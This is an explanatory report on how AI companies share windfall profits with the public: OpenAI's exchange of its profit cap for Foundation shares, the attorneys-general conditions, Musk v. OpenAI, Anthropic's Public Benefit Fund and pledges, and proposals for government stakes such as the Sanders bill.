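### Comparing the cap with the shares

Let V be the total value of OpenAI to all its owners, and let X be the most that investors and employees could have received under the cap. With the cap, the nonprofit gets V − X, or nothing if V is below X. With the shares, it gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V is X/0.74, and above that point the nonprofit gets more with the cap.

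Because OpenAI has not published X, the table uses three values:

- $250 billion, from the ceilings reported in 2023 and the first round
- $1 trillion, an assumption that allows for about $83 billion of later investment with a cap of nine times
- $3.85 trillion, which is what $250 billion becomes after 15 years of growth at 20 percent

The shares yield more than the cap only when the company is worth less than $338 billion, $1.35 trillion or $5.2 trillion respectively. The last column assumes the warrant covers new shares equal to a tenth of those issued, at ten times the October 2025 price. Figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

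| Value of OpenAI (V) | Cap, X = 250 | Cap, X = 1,000 | Cap, X = 3,850 | 26% of shares | Shares and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| 500 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 0 | 0 | 260 | 260 |
| 2,000 | 1,750 | 1,000 | 0 | 520 | 520 |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,000 | 1,150 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 9,750 | 9,000 | 6,150 | 2,600 | 2,936 |
| 50,000 | 49,750 | 49,000 | 46,150 | 13,000 | 16,027 |

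The zeros slightly understate what the nonprofit would have received under the cap, because it also held a capped stake, which it received in 2019 in return for assets it transferred to the business. Reuters put that stake at about 2 percent in 2023. The table also omits taxes, the timing of payments and any new shares OpenAI issues. New shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage, just as new capped investors would have raised X.

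A warrant for a tenth of the shares adds $336 billion when OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, far less than the nonprofit lost. A larger warrant would add more, but the gain is limited because the warrant pays nothing on the first $5 trillion of the company's value. If the warrant were large enough to give the Foundation every dollar above $5 trillion, the Foundation would have that amount plus 26 percent of the first $5 trillion, or $1.3 trillion. Its total would be OpenAI's total value minus $3.7 trillion.

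Even the most generous possible warrant, one giving the Foundation every dollar above $5 trillion, would therefore only match a profit cap with X at $3.7 trillion. If X was lower, the nonprofit gave up money in every outcome above $5 trillion, whatever the warrant's secret terms. If the cap really was growing by 20 percent a year, X might have passed $3.7 trillion before the warrant expired. But no other stockholder would have agreed to such a generous warrant, so the actual one must be smaller.

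Whether the nonprofit lost by taking shares also depends on how likely a windfall was. Suppose OpenAI had a 96 percent chance of ending up worth $100 billion and a 4 percent chance of ending up worth $10 trillion, which averages to about its $500 billion valuation. With X at $1 trillion, the nonprofit's right to the excess would be worth 4 percent of $9 trillion, or $360 billion, while 26 percent of the shares would be worth $129 billion. If OpenAI were instead certain to be worth $500 billion, the right to the excess would be worth nothing and the shares would be worth $130 billion.

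The shares look more generous than the Oxford clause, though. In the $5 trillion example, a firm would owe about a tenth of its profits under the Oxford brackets, while the Foundation would own 26 percent of the profits left after tax. A firm would owe more than 26 percent under the Oxford rates only if its profits exceeded 13 percent of gross world product. The Foundation also benefits from ordinary success, on which a firm would owe little or nothing under the Oxford clause.

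### Arguments over the exchange

Before the final terms came out, over 50 Californian organisations asked the state's attorney general to protect up to $300 billion in charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. After they came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. The probability example above shows how he could be right even though the nonprofit's formal stake had been only about 2 percent. Comparing 2 percent with 26 percent leaves out the nonprofit's earlier right to everything above the caps, which was the valuable part.

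Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups, was more cautious. Its signatories said they would be pleased if the shares and warrant matched the expected value of the old rights, based on the projections OpenAI had shown investors. They thought this unlikely, and considered the exchange a loss for the public if the new package was worth less. They could not be sure because OpenAI had not disclosed the old caps or the terms of the warrant.

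OpenAI defends replacing the cap with shares by saying that the nonprofit now has money it can use. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the Foundation had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrived, and that its stake would gain value as the company succeeded. He announced that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades for its first large payment, or never received one.

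OpenAI also argued that a company unable to raise enough capital would lose to competitors that have no charitable mission. If so, OpenAI would be worth less with the cap, and the cap and the shares shouldn't be compared at the same V. Suppose X is $1 trillion and the new shares let OpenAI reach a value of $2 trillion. The Foundation would get $520 billion. Under the cap, OpenAI would have to be worth $1.52 trillion for the Foundation to get as much. The shares are therefore the better deal for the Foundation if the extra capital raised OpenAI's value by at least a third, which is plausible.

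If the company reaches $10 trillion, however, the Foundation's shares are worth $2.6 trillion. Under the cap, the Foundation's stake would have been worth as much in a company valued at only $3.6 trillion, so the extra capital would have to nearly triple the company's value to justify the exchange. OpenAI's defence is therefore weaker for the windfall that the cap was designed for than for ordinary success.

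As a compromise, OpenAI could have kept more of the windfall for the Foundation by giving it fewer shares at the start and a larger percentage as the company grew, as in the Oxford brackets. The warrant works somewhat like this, but it has only one threshold, at ten times the starting price, and a single expiry date.

The Not For Private Gain statement also warned that the warrant would tempt the Foundation to favour speed when the public needed caution. The old right had some of the same effect, since it paid nothing until OpenAI became extremely valuable, but it had no deadline. A Foundation director deciding in 2039 whether to delay a product would know that the Foundation might lose its extra shares as a result.

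The change also affects how much safer OpenAI's structure could make a race. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, suppose that only Alder, the leader, gives part of its prize to a charity, and that Birch values that charity 80 percent as much as its own profits. Giving the charity a 26 percent share raises the winner's safety from 0.40 to 0.47. Under the old cap, if the company were worth ten times X, 90 percent of the prize would go to the charity and safety would reach 0.87. Real rivals may value the OpenAI Foundation much less, because Altman and most of the company's other directors sit on its board. If Birch saw no difference between the charity and Alder, neither arrangement would make the race safer.

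### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI promised at its founding that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The promise did not forbid the nonprofit from exchanging those assets. OpenAI's lawyers argued that they were mainly its interests in the business, and that it could swap them for shares of fair value without diverting anything from charity. The dispute was therefore about the price, and about who would represent the public when the same people led both sides of the exchange.

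OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The OpenAI nonprofit's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings began reviewing the restructuring in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets in his state. Either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring.

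Both agreed not to object, in return for conditions that mostly concern control and safety. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of an AI system, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

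The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned after almost all of OpenAI's employees supported him. At the closing, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair also served on the company's board. The conditions require a second director to leave the company's board within a year, but most would still serve on both boards.

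The financial conditions are much more limited. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes Bonta's agreement conditional on the transaction being fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". It does not include an estimate of what the old right was worth or mention the warrant. It also does not require the Foundation to spend any particular amount, or to spend money on people outside the United States.

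The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of the special shares that carry its right to appoint directors. The requirement does not list selling its ordinary shares or settling the warrant early for cash, so a future board might do either without giving this notice. Its directors would still owe duties to the mission, and Bonta's successors could investigate.

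Even so, the memorandum is stronger than a private windfall clause, which the company and the charity could cancel between themselves. OpenAI can end the agreement only with the written consent of the attorney general, who does not depend on OpenAI for money, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. But the public has to rely on the attorney general to act, because members of the public who think the Foundation received too little have no rights under the memorandum.

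### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises himself. He had contributed $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claiming they had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. One claim was breach of a charitable trust, which means using property for something other than the charitable purpose it was given for. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

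Musk asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The state had refused by April 2025, according to the letter from OpenAI's lawyers, and he continued in his own name. When the two attorneys general accepted the restructuring that October, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said that they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). California's memorandum does expressly leave other lawsuits unaffected.

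The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk argued that OpenAI's development had betrayed its original purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit and had needed far more money than donors would give, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to choose between these accounts. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two to sue for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for a third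 claim. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew, or should have known, before the cut-offs.

Musk said that he would appeal. An appeal that xAI brought in the summer of 2026 belongs to a separate case, about trade secrets.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's founding promises were legally binding or whether OpenAI had broken them. OpenAI could keep its structure without having to show that it was consistent with those promises. The court also left little guidance on whether a donor can enforce such promises. The judge let Musk's claims reach a jury, so she had not ruled out such a suit from the start, but other courts are not required to follow her.

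The ruling on timing is a warning for anyone who hopes to enforce a windfall pledge. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, and at each step a donor could reasonably have waited to see what happened. Someone who objected to the 2019 structure had about three years to sue, and that period ended in the year ChatGPT appeared. There was no windfall to fight over during that time, and a lawsuit would have looked like a dispute about paperwork. A stockholder who wants to challenge a windfall clause faces the same difficulty, because the time to sue may run out before there is any windfall.

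The case also shows that a competitor may be willing to pay for such a lawsuit. Musk had the money and patience that most charities lack, and winning would have severely weakened a rival of his own company. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. A rival would not have this motive to sue over a windfall clause, because paying the charity would leave the defendant's business intact.

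A challenge to the 2025 exchange might have to be filed by October 2028, if a court allowed three years from the closing. The warrant does not expire until 2040, so the public might not learn what the nonprofit gave up until twelve years after that deadline.

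## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. On October 18, 2026, a month before it first sold stock to the public, it announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders agreed. The Fund can grow as the company's value rises. But Anthropic owns the Fund, and its board decides whether to add anything beyond the first 5 percent.

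### The terms

The Fund is a limited liability company whose only owner is Anthropic. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the board may give the Fund another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. The Fund could donate to nonprofits, send money directly to particular groups or help workers affected by AI. Anthropic said that none of the Fund's equity would go to lobbying or political contributions.

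Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity because an LLC can give in more ways. The company's blog post, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, gives the labour market as an example. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on the labour market, but wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed". In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the main challenge in an economy transformed by AI would be sharing the benefits, not encouraging growth.

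Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the announcement did not specify the baseline, any ceiling on the Fund's stake, its governance or its timetable for giving money away. Anthropic promised more details in the following months.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing put the Fund's holding at 846,840,960 shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. After the listing, UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relayed a TechCrunch report that the Fund had received its shares. The stockholders had therefore presumably approved.

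Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports that there were about 13.2 billion shares after the sale. The "fully diluted" total, which includes all the shares employees might receive later, is about 18.1 billion and values the company at $1.5 trillion. The Fund holds about 4.7 percent of the fully diluted total, a stake worth $70 billion at the offer price.

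That sum changes with the share price. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stock closed its first day at $97.17. It closed its second at $88.91, so the Fund lost about $7 billion in a day. The Fund had not yet given anything away. An American private foundation must generally pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, which would be $3.5 billion for the Fund, but that rule does not apply to an LLC.

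### How far the stake could grow

"Every 50 percent increase" could mean that each threshold is 50 percent above the last one, or that each step equals half the original baseline. UA.News gives the baseline as the $83 offer price and the first threshold as $124.50, which fits both readings. The second threshold would be $186.75 on the first reading and $166 on the second.

The table shows the Fund's stake if the board adds the full 2 percentage points at every step.

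| Share price | Multiple of the offer price | Stake with compounding steps | Stake with steps counted from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| $415 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |

If Anthropic's value rose tenfold, to about $15 trillion, the Fund would hold $2.25 trillion on the first reading and $6.15 trillion on the second.

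The 50% rises probably compound. Mint's account of the prospectus says the board can add shares with "each successive 50% rise in share price". UA.News measures each rise against the offer price, which fits the other reading better. But if every step were counted from the offer price and there were no ceiling, the Fund could own 99 percent of Anthropic once the shares reached 24.5 times that price, which investors would be unlikely to have accepted, even as an option.

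Even the smaller figure compares well with the illustrative Oxford rates. Ignoring taxes, a windfall clause at those rates would take more than 5 percent of Anthropic's profits only if they exceeded about 1.3 percent of gross world product, or $1.5 trillion a year in a $120 trillion economy. It would take more than 15 percent only if profits exceeded about $4.6 trillion a year. Below that level, a 15 percent stake is worth more to the public, provided that the Fund spends it.

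The steps have a small flaw that the Oxford brackets avoid. When the share price reaches $124.50, the other owners' stake can fall from 95 to 93 percent at once, and the price must then rise about another 2 percent to restore the value of their stake. This effect is too small to make managers hold the price down. But it makes each step a visible decision to give up a large sum, about $45 billion at the first threshold, and the board may decline or add less.

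### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic said that roughly 20 percent of its shares would go to public purposes. Most of those shares come from promises other than the fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity.

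Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' holdings at the end of September 2026. Together they had 1.70 billion shares, so their part, 80 percent, is 1.36 billion. UA.News reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for the match, and that employees may have pledged about $23 billion of their own. At the $95 share price used in that estimate, $23 billion is about 240 million shares.

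| Pledge | Shares (millions) | Share of fully diluted total |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 4.7% |
| Founders | 1,361 | 7.5% |
| Company match | 550 | 3.0% |
| Employees | 240 | 1.3% |
| Total | about 3,000 | 16.6% |

The total falls short of 20 percent partly because Anthropic made its estimate before it issued new shares in November. Without those shares, the same pledges come to nearly 18 percent. Employees may also have pledged more since September.

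The founders' pledge is the largest item, and it is not binding, according to Mint. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued it at $112 billion. The founders would lose little power by fulfilling the pledge, because they jointly own a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters. Each founder can sell or give away up to 98 percent of their ordinary stock without losing a say in how that share votes.

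The match looks more like a debt, because Anthropic has set aside stock for obligations it has already taken on. It gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving employees and one for each share donated by newer staff. About half of employees take part. They choose the causes, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the donations that do the most good. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

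Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who called the pledged money a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. But the founders and employees decide where it goes, and none of it has to help people who lose their jobs to AI.

### What binds Anthropic

Anthropic has promised the shares to its own subsidiary, not to an independent distributor. The subsidiary's managers answer to Anthropic, so they are unlikely to sue the company.

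The first 5 percent is in one respect a firmer commitment than a windfall clause, because Anthropic issued the shares at the start instead of promising to pay decades later. But because Anthropic owns the Fund and the Fund owns part of Anthropic, no wealth leaves the company until the Fund gives money or shares to someone else. If Anthropic closed the Fund, it would get its shares back, and the other stockholders' stakes would be as large as before it issued them. Only a restriction in the Fund's documents or an agreement with an outsider could prevent this.

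The board is not obliged to add the additional shares. It promised only to have the option, so it could add none after a tenfold rise without breaking its promise.

Outsiders could enforce little of the pledge. American courts may hold a donor to a pledge made to a particular charity, but the announcement names no recipient. If the Fund signed a grant agreement with a charity, that charity could sue for its grant, but not for the rest of the $70 billion. Attorneys general supervise the assets of charities, and those of California and Delaware used this authority to obtain conditions from OpenAI. They would have no comparable authority over a business subsidiary unless Anthropic had legally dedicated the shares to charity.

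Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its stockholders can sue over how it balances its duties if they hold a large enough stake. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that several investors can combine their holdings to reach it. While Anthropic was private, the required stake was worth about $19 billion at its May valuation. Now that its shares trade publicly, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares.

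An advocacy group could therefore buy enough stock to bring a case, but it would probably lose. A decision to keep the Fund at 5 percent would very likely meet the lenient standard that Delaware sets for such directors. Most other stockholders would have no reason to join the case, since they own a larger part of the company if the Fund gives less away.

The public will also find it hard to judge the Fund's results. The law requires the company to report on its public benefit at least every two years but does not require an independent audit. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought Anthropic's governance gave it wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when the public benefit became costly.

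### Who controls the Fund

Anthropic is the Fund's sole owner, so Anthropic's board ultimately controls it. That board is less tied to investors than most. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and that the founders' special share is enough to elect the other three. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and public policy.

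A board majority elected by people with no money at stake is more likely to approve additional shares for the Fund than a board chosen by investors. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he expects the founders to keep running the company indefinitely.

Faisal reports that the Fund holds Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. This follows the Oxford advice to share wealth without giving the recipients a say over the technology. The shares would generally convert into voting shares if the Fund passed them to a charity or to members of the public, but the new owners could not outvote the founders' 50.1 percent.

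OpenAI has the reverse arrangement, in which the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. Anthropic's leaders control both the business and its giving, and the objection that a pledge can make winning more attractive to a chief executive is based on this kind of control. The ban on political spending rules out one obvious use of the money, but it may still allow grants to research groups that influence AI policy.

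### Rivals and investors

The Fund is too small to make a race much safer. In the earlier example, Alder leads Birch, and the winner's safety is 0.40 when neither has pledged anything. If only Alder pledges 5 percent of its prize, and Birch values the recipient 80 percent as much as its own profits, safety rises to 0.41. It would reach 0.44 with a stake of 15 percent and 0.53 with 41 percent, but Birch would have to expect Alder's board to approve each increase and to like a fund that Alder controls. If Birch values money in the fund no more than money held by Alder's other owners, safety stays at 0.40.

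Anthropic's prospectus also does not suggest that the company has less to lose by coming second. Mowshowitz reads it as telling investors that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI systems to build better ones, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. He also thinks the company is unwilling to slow down alone. Anthropic may want a calmer race, since Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but it is relying on coordination to get one.

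The listing does offer some evidence on a different worry, that investors would avoid a company that had promised to give money away. Anthropic priced its shares $5 above the top of its first proposed range, and investors reportedly asked for about six times as many shares as were on offer. They knew about the Fund, so a pledge of 5 percent did not prevent the largest share sale on record. OpenAI's investors had objected to a cap on their returns, which could cost them far more than a 5 percent pledge. The sale therefore does not show how investors would react to a pledge large enough to slow a race.

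### Elon Musk's promise

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI, responded on X by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". The next day he wrote that he planned to give a share of SpaceX to "every kid in America" in 2027 and that it would be "the first of many".

The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* valued SpaceX's promise at close to $11 billion, based on about 73 million children in the United States and that day's closing share price of $147.96. That is about 0.6 percent of SpaceX. Anthropic's Fund, divided among the same children at the offer price, would give each about $960, compared with $148 from SpaceX.

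Musk did not explain in his posts how the plan would work, including whether SpaceX would issue new shares or he would give away his own, who would hold the shares for the children, and when a child could sell them. The shares could go through Trump Accounts, the federal programme of children's investment accounts, to which SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, has pledged more than $320 million of the company's stock.

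The promise is currently weaker than Anthropic's, which is backed by a prospectus and a known number of shares. It would also exclude everyone outside the United States and give children from rich families as much as children from poor ones. But a share owned by a child would be much harder to take back than one held by a company's subsidiary, and no executive would decide how the child used the money.

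## Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

Anthropic created its Fund voluntarily, and its board can decide not to add to it. In 2026 a US senator, OpenAI's executives and President Donald Trump all raised the alternative of having the government own part of the leading AI companies on the public's behalf. The public would then share in the profits as an owner, without having to enforce a promise.

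Most proposals use a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. The usual American model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska created it by constitutional amendment in 1976, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*.

### OpenAI's 5 percent proposal

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Sam Altman wanted every leading US developer to put the same percentage into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 per US resident, at its March valuation of $852 billion. Quartz (2026) listed Anthropic, Google and Meta among the other proposed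 contributors and said it was unclear whether any would agree.

The 5 percent figure comes from unnamed sources, one of whom told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). OpenAI's policy paper from earlier that year suggested a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but press accounts of the paper mention no percentage.

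Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. The timing gives this view some support, because Washington had just delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful systems widely. A government that owned OpenAI shares would lose money by delaying a release. The loss would be small for a national treasury, about $4 billion if a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth. But Axios reported that the shares might go into children's Trump Accounts, where millions of parents would see the loss.

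### The Sanders bill

On June 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent, announced a plan for the public to own 50 percent of AI companies. Altman met him soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman said he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies but could not support a stake that large.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, whether or not it made a profit. The tax would cover developers of large AI models, operators of AI data centres, makers of advanced robots and suppliers of the chips that AI companies use. NVIDIA would therefore have to pay it, although a windfall clause signed only by developers would not cover NVIDIA.

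A company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of every class of its stock. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100, which would halve the existing owners' stakes. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes this as a one-time tax. But the bill also requires the company to give the Treasury a free share for every share it issues later, including shares for employees. Suppose Alder is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, so its private owners hold $50 billion. It then sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth $10 billion. Alder is now worth $110 billion, of which the Treasury holds $55 billion, the new investors $10 billion and the original owners $45 billion. The original owners break even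 only if the data centre adds $20 billion to Alder's value.

This could burden a fast-growing developer more than the initial tax, because it makes raising money by selling shares expensive. Alder could borrow instead, but a company that is losing money can borrow only a limited amount.

Sanders's plan would give the public power as well as money. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, would vote the government's shares and put representatives on each company's board. The president would choose from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and no more than four members could belong to one party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue those goals at the stockholders' expense, and nobody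 could sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the government could block decisions that need a majority but could not pass them on its own.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI, so Google would have to split its AI systems from its search engine. On a literal reading, the proposal would also bar companies outside AI from owning part of an AI company, so Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI.

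Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Alaskans received $1,000 each in 2025, down from $3,284 in 2022.

There might not be enough money for those payments. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so it would have to rely on dividends. An annual payout of five percent of $7 trillion would be $350 billion. The companies' other owners would receive as much as the fund, so total dividends would have to be $700 billion a year, more than twice NVIDIA's latest annualized operating income. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Because the fund could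 not sell shares, it also could not diversify as Alaska's does, and its value would depend on a single industry.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the comparison with Alaska. He argues that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). According to the bill's findings, AI is also a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. But if contributing to that material entitles people to a share of the wealth, people outside the United States are entitled to one too, and the bill gives them nothing.

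The bill's findings also list Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, which overstates their agreement. Musk had proposed government cheques, not public ownership. According to an Associated Press story on WTOP, Anthropic's policy framework set out responses to three levels of economic disruption and listed sovereign wealth funds among several options for the worst one, in which unemployment reached an unprecedented level.

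### The White House's response

On June 5, before anyone had reported OpenAI's figure, Trump told reporters that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public" and that his administration would look into it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). The White House did not say how much it wanted to own or what it would do with the shares. Fortune (2026) cited a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a wealth fund, but none exists, and DeHaven points out that an executive order cannot create one.

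The Trump administration has also bought stakes in individual companies at an unusual pace. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals worth around $30 billion by October 2026. The largest was a stake in the chip maker Intel, bought for $8.9 billion, which had risen in value to $61 billion and then fallen to about $41 billion. The Intel deal relied on an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but Axios expected that stakes in AI developers would need a new one.

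In November Trump said that he had thought about a government stake in NVIDIA and that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, which found no sign of talks. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that he had also told an interviewer he worried about legal problems, including possible charges of insider trading.

As of December 2026, neither proposal has made visible progress. OpenAI's has not become a bill, and no other developer has publicly agreed to it. Sanders's bill, S. 4825, has one sponsor. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

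### How a stake differs from a windfall clause

| | Windfall clause | OpenAI's proposal | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company owes something | Only when profits are extremely high | When it joins | When AI receipts pass $200 million a year |
| Voluntary or compelled | Voluntary, then binding | Offered by OpenAI, but probably needs a law | Compelled |
| Recipients | People anywhere | Americans | Americans |
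| Money or votes | Money | Money, with voting rights not settled | Money, votes and board seats |

Once a company has transferred shares to the government, the public does not have to wait decades and then sue for its portion of the profits, as it might under a windfall clause. But the shares lose value if the company does badly, a risk the public does not bear under a windfall clause.

The table shows the yields for a firm with profits of either 0.2 percent or 2 percent of gross world product, in a $120 trillion economy. They are calculated without taxes, on the assumption that the firm pays out all its profits.

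| | Profits of $240 billion (0.2% of GWP) | Profits of $2.4 trillion (2% of GWP) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford brackets | $1.2 billion | $251 billion |
| 5 percent stake | $12 billion | $120 billion |
| 50 percent stake | $120 billion | $1.2 trillion |

The 5 percent stake yields ten times as much as the Oxford brackets at the lower level of profit, but less than half as much at the higher level. The 50 percent stake yields more than the brackets at every level, because even a firm with profits equal to all of world output would owe only 46.8 percent of them under the brackets.

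Dividends come out of profits after tax, so at the US federal rate of 21 percent the 5 percent stake would bring in about $9.5 billion at the lower profit level and $95 billion at the higher one. Companies also keep some profits to reinvest. If the firm paid out only a fifth of its profits, the stake would yield $24 billion in cash at the higher level, before tax. The retained profits should raise the value of the shares, but a fund that cannot sell its shares could not spend that gain.

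A public stake in every company would also raise money when profits are spread across many firms. The ten firms in the earlier example, each earning 0.9 percent of GWP, would together owe $96 billion under the Oxford brackets, while a 5 percent stake in all ten would yield $540 billion.

The amount each person gets depends on who receives the money as well as on the total. At the higher level of profit, the 5 percent stake would give each American about $350 a year. The Oxford payment is twice as large in total, but it would give each person only about $30 if divided among everyone in the world.

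### Taxing the windfall instead

Axios reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to OpenAI's proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax applies to every profitable company, including those that would never sign a pledge. The government already has an agency to collect it, and would not become a part-owner of companies it regulates. DeHaven stresses the last point because the government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them.

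The corporate tax already takes more than the Oxford clause would. If a firm earning $2.4 trillion paid the full 21 percent, it would owe $504 billion, twice what it would owe under the clause. Congress could collect as much as the clause would by raising that firm's tax rate by about 10.5 percentage points.

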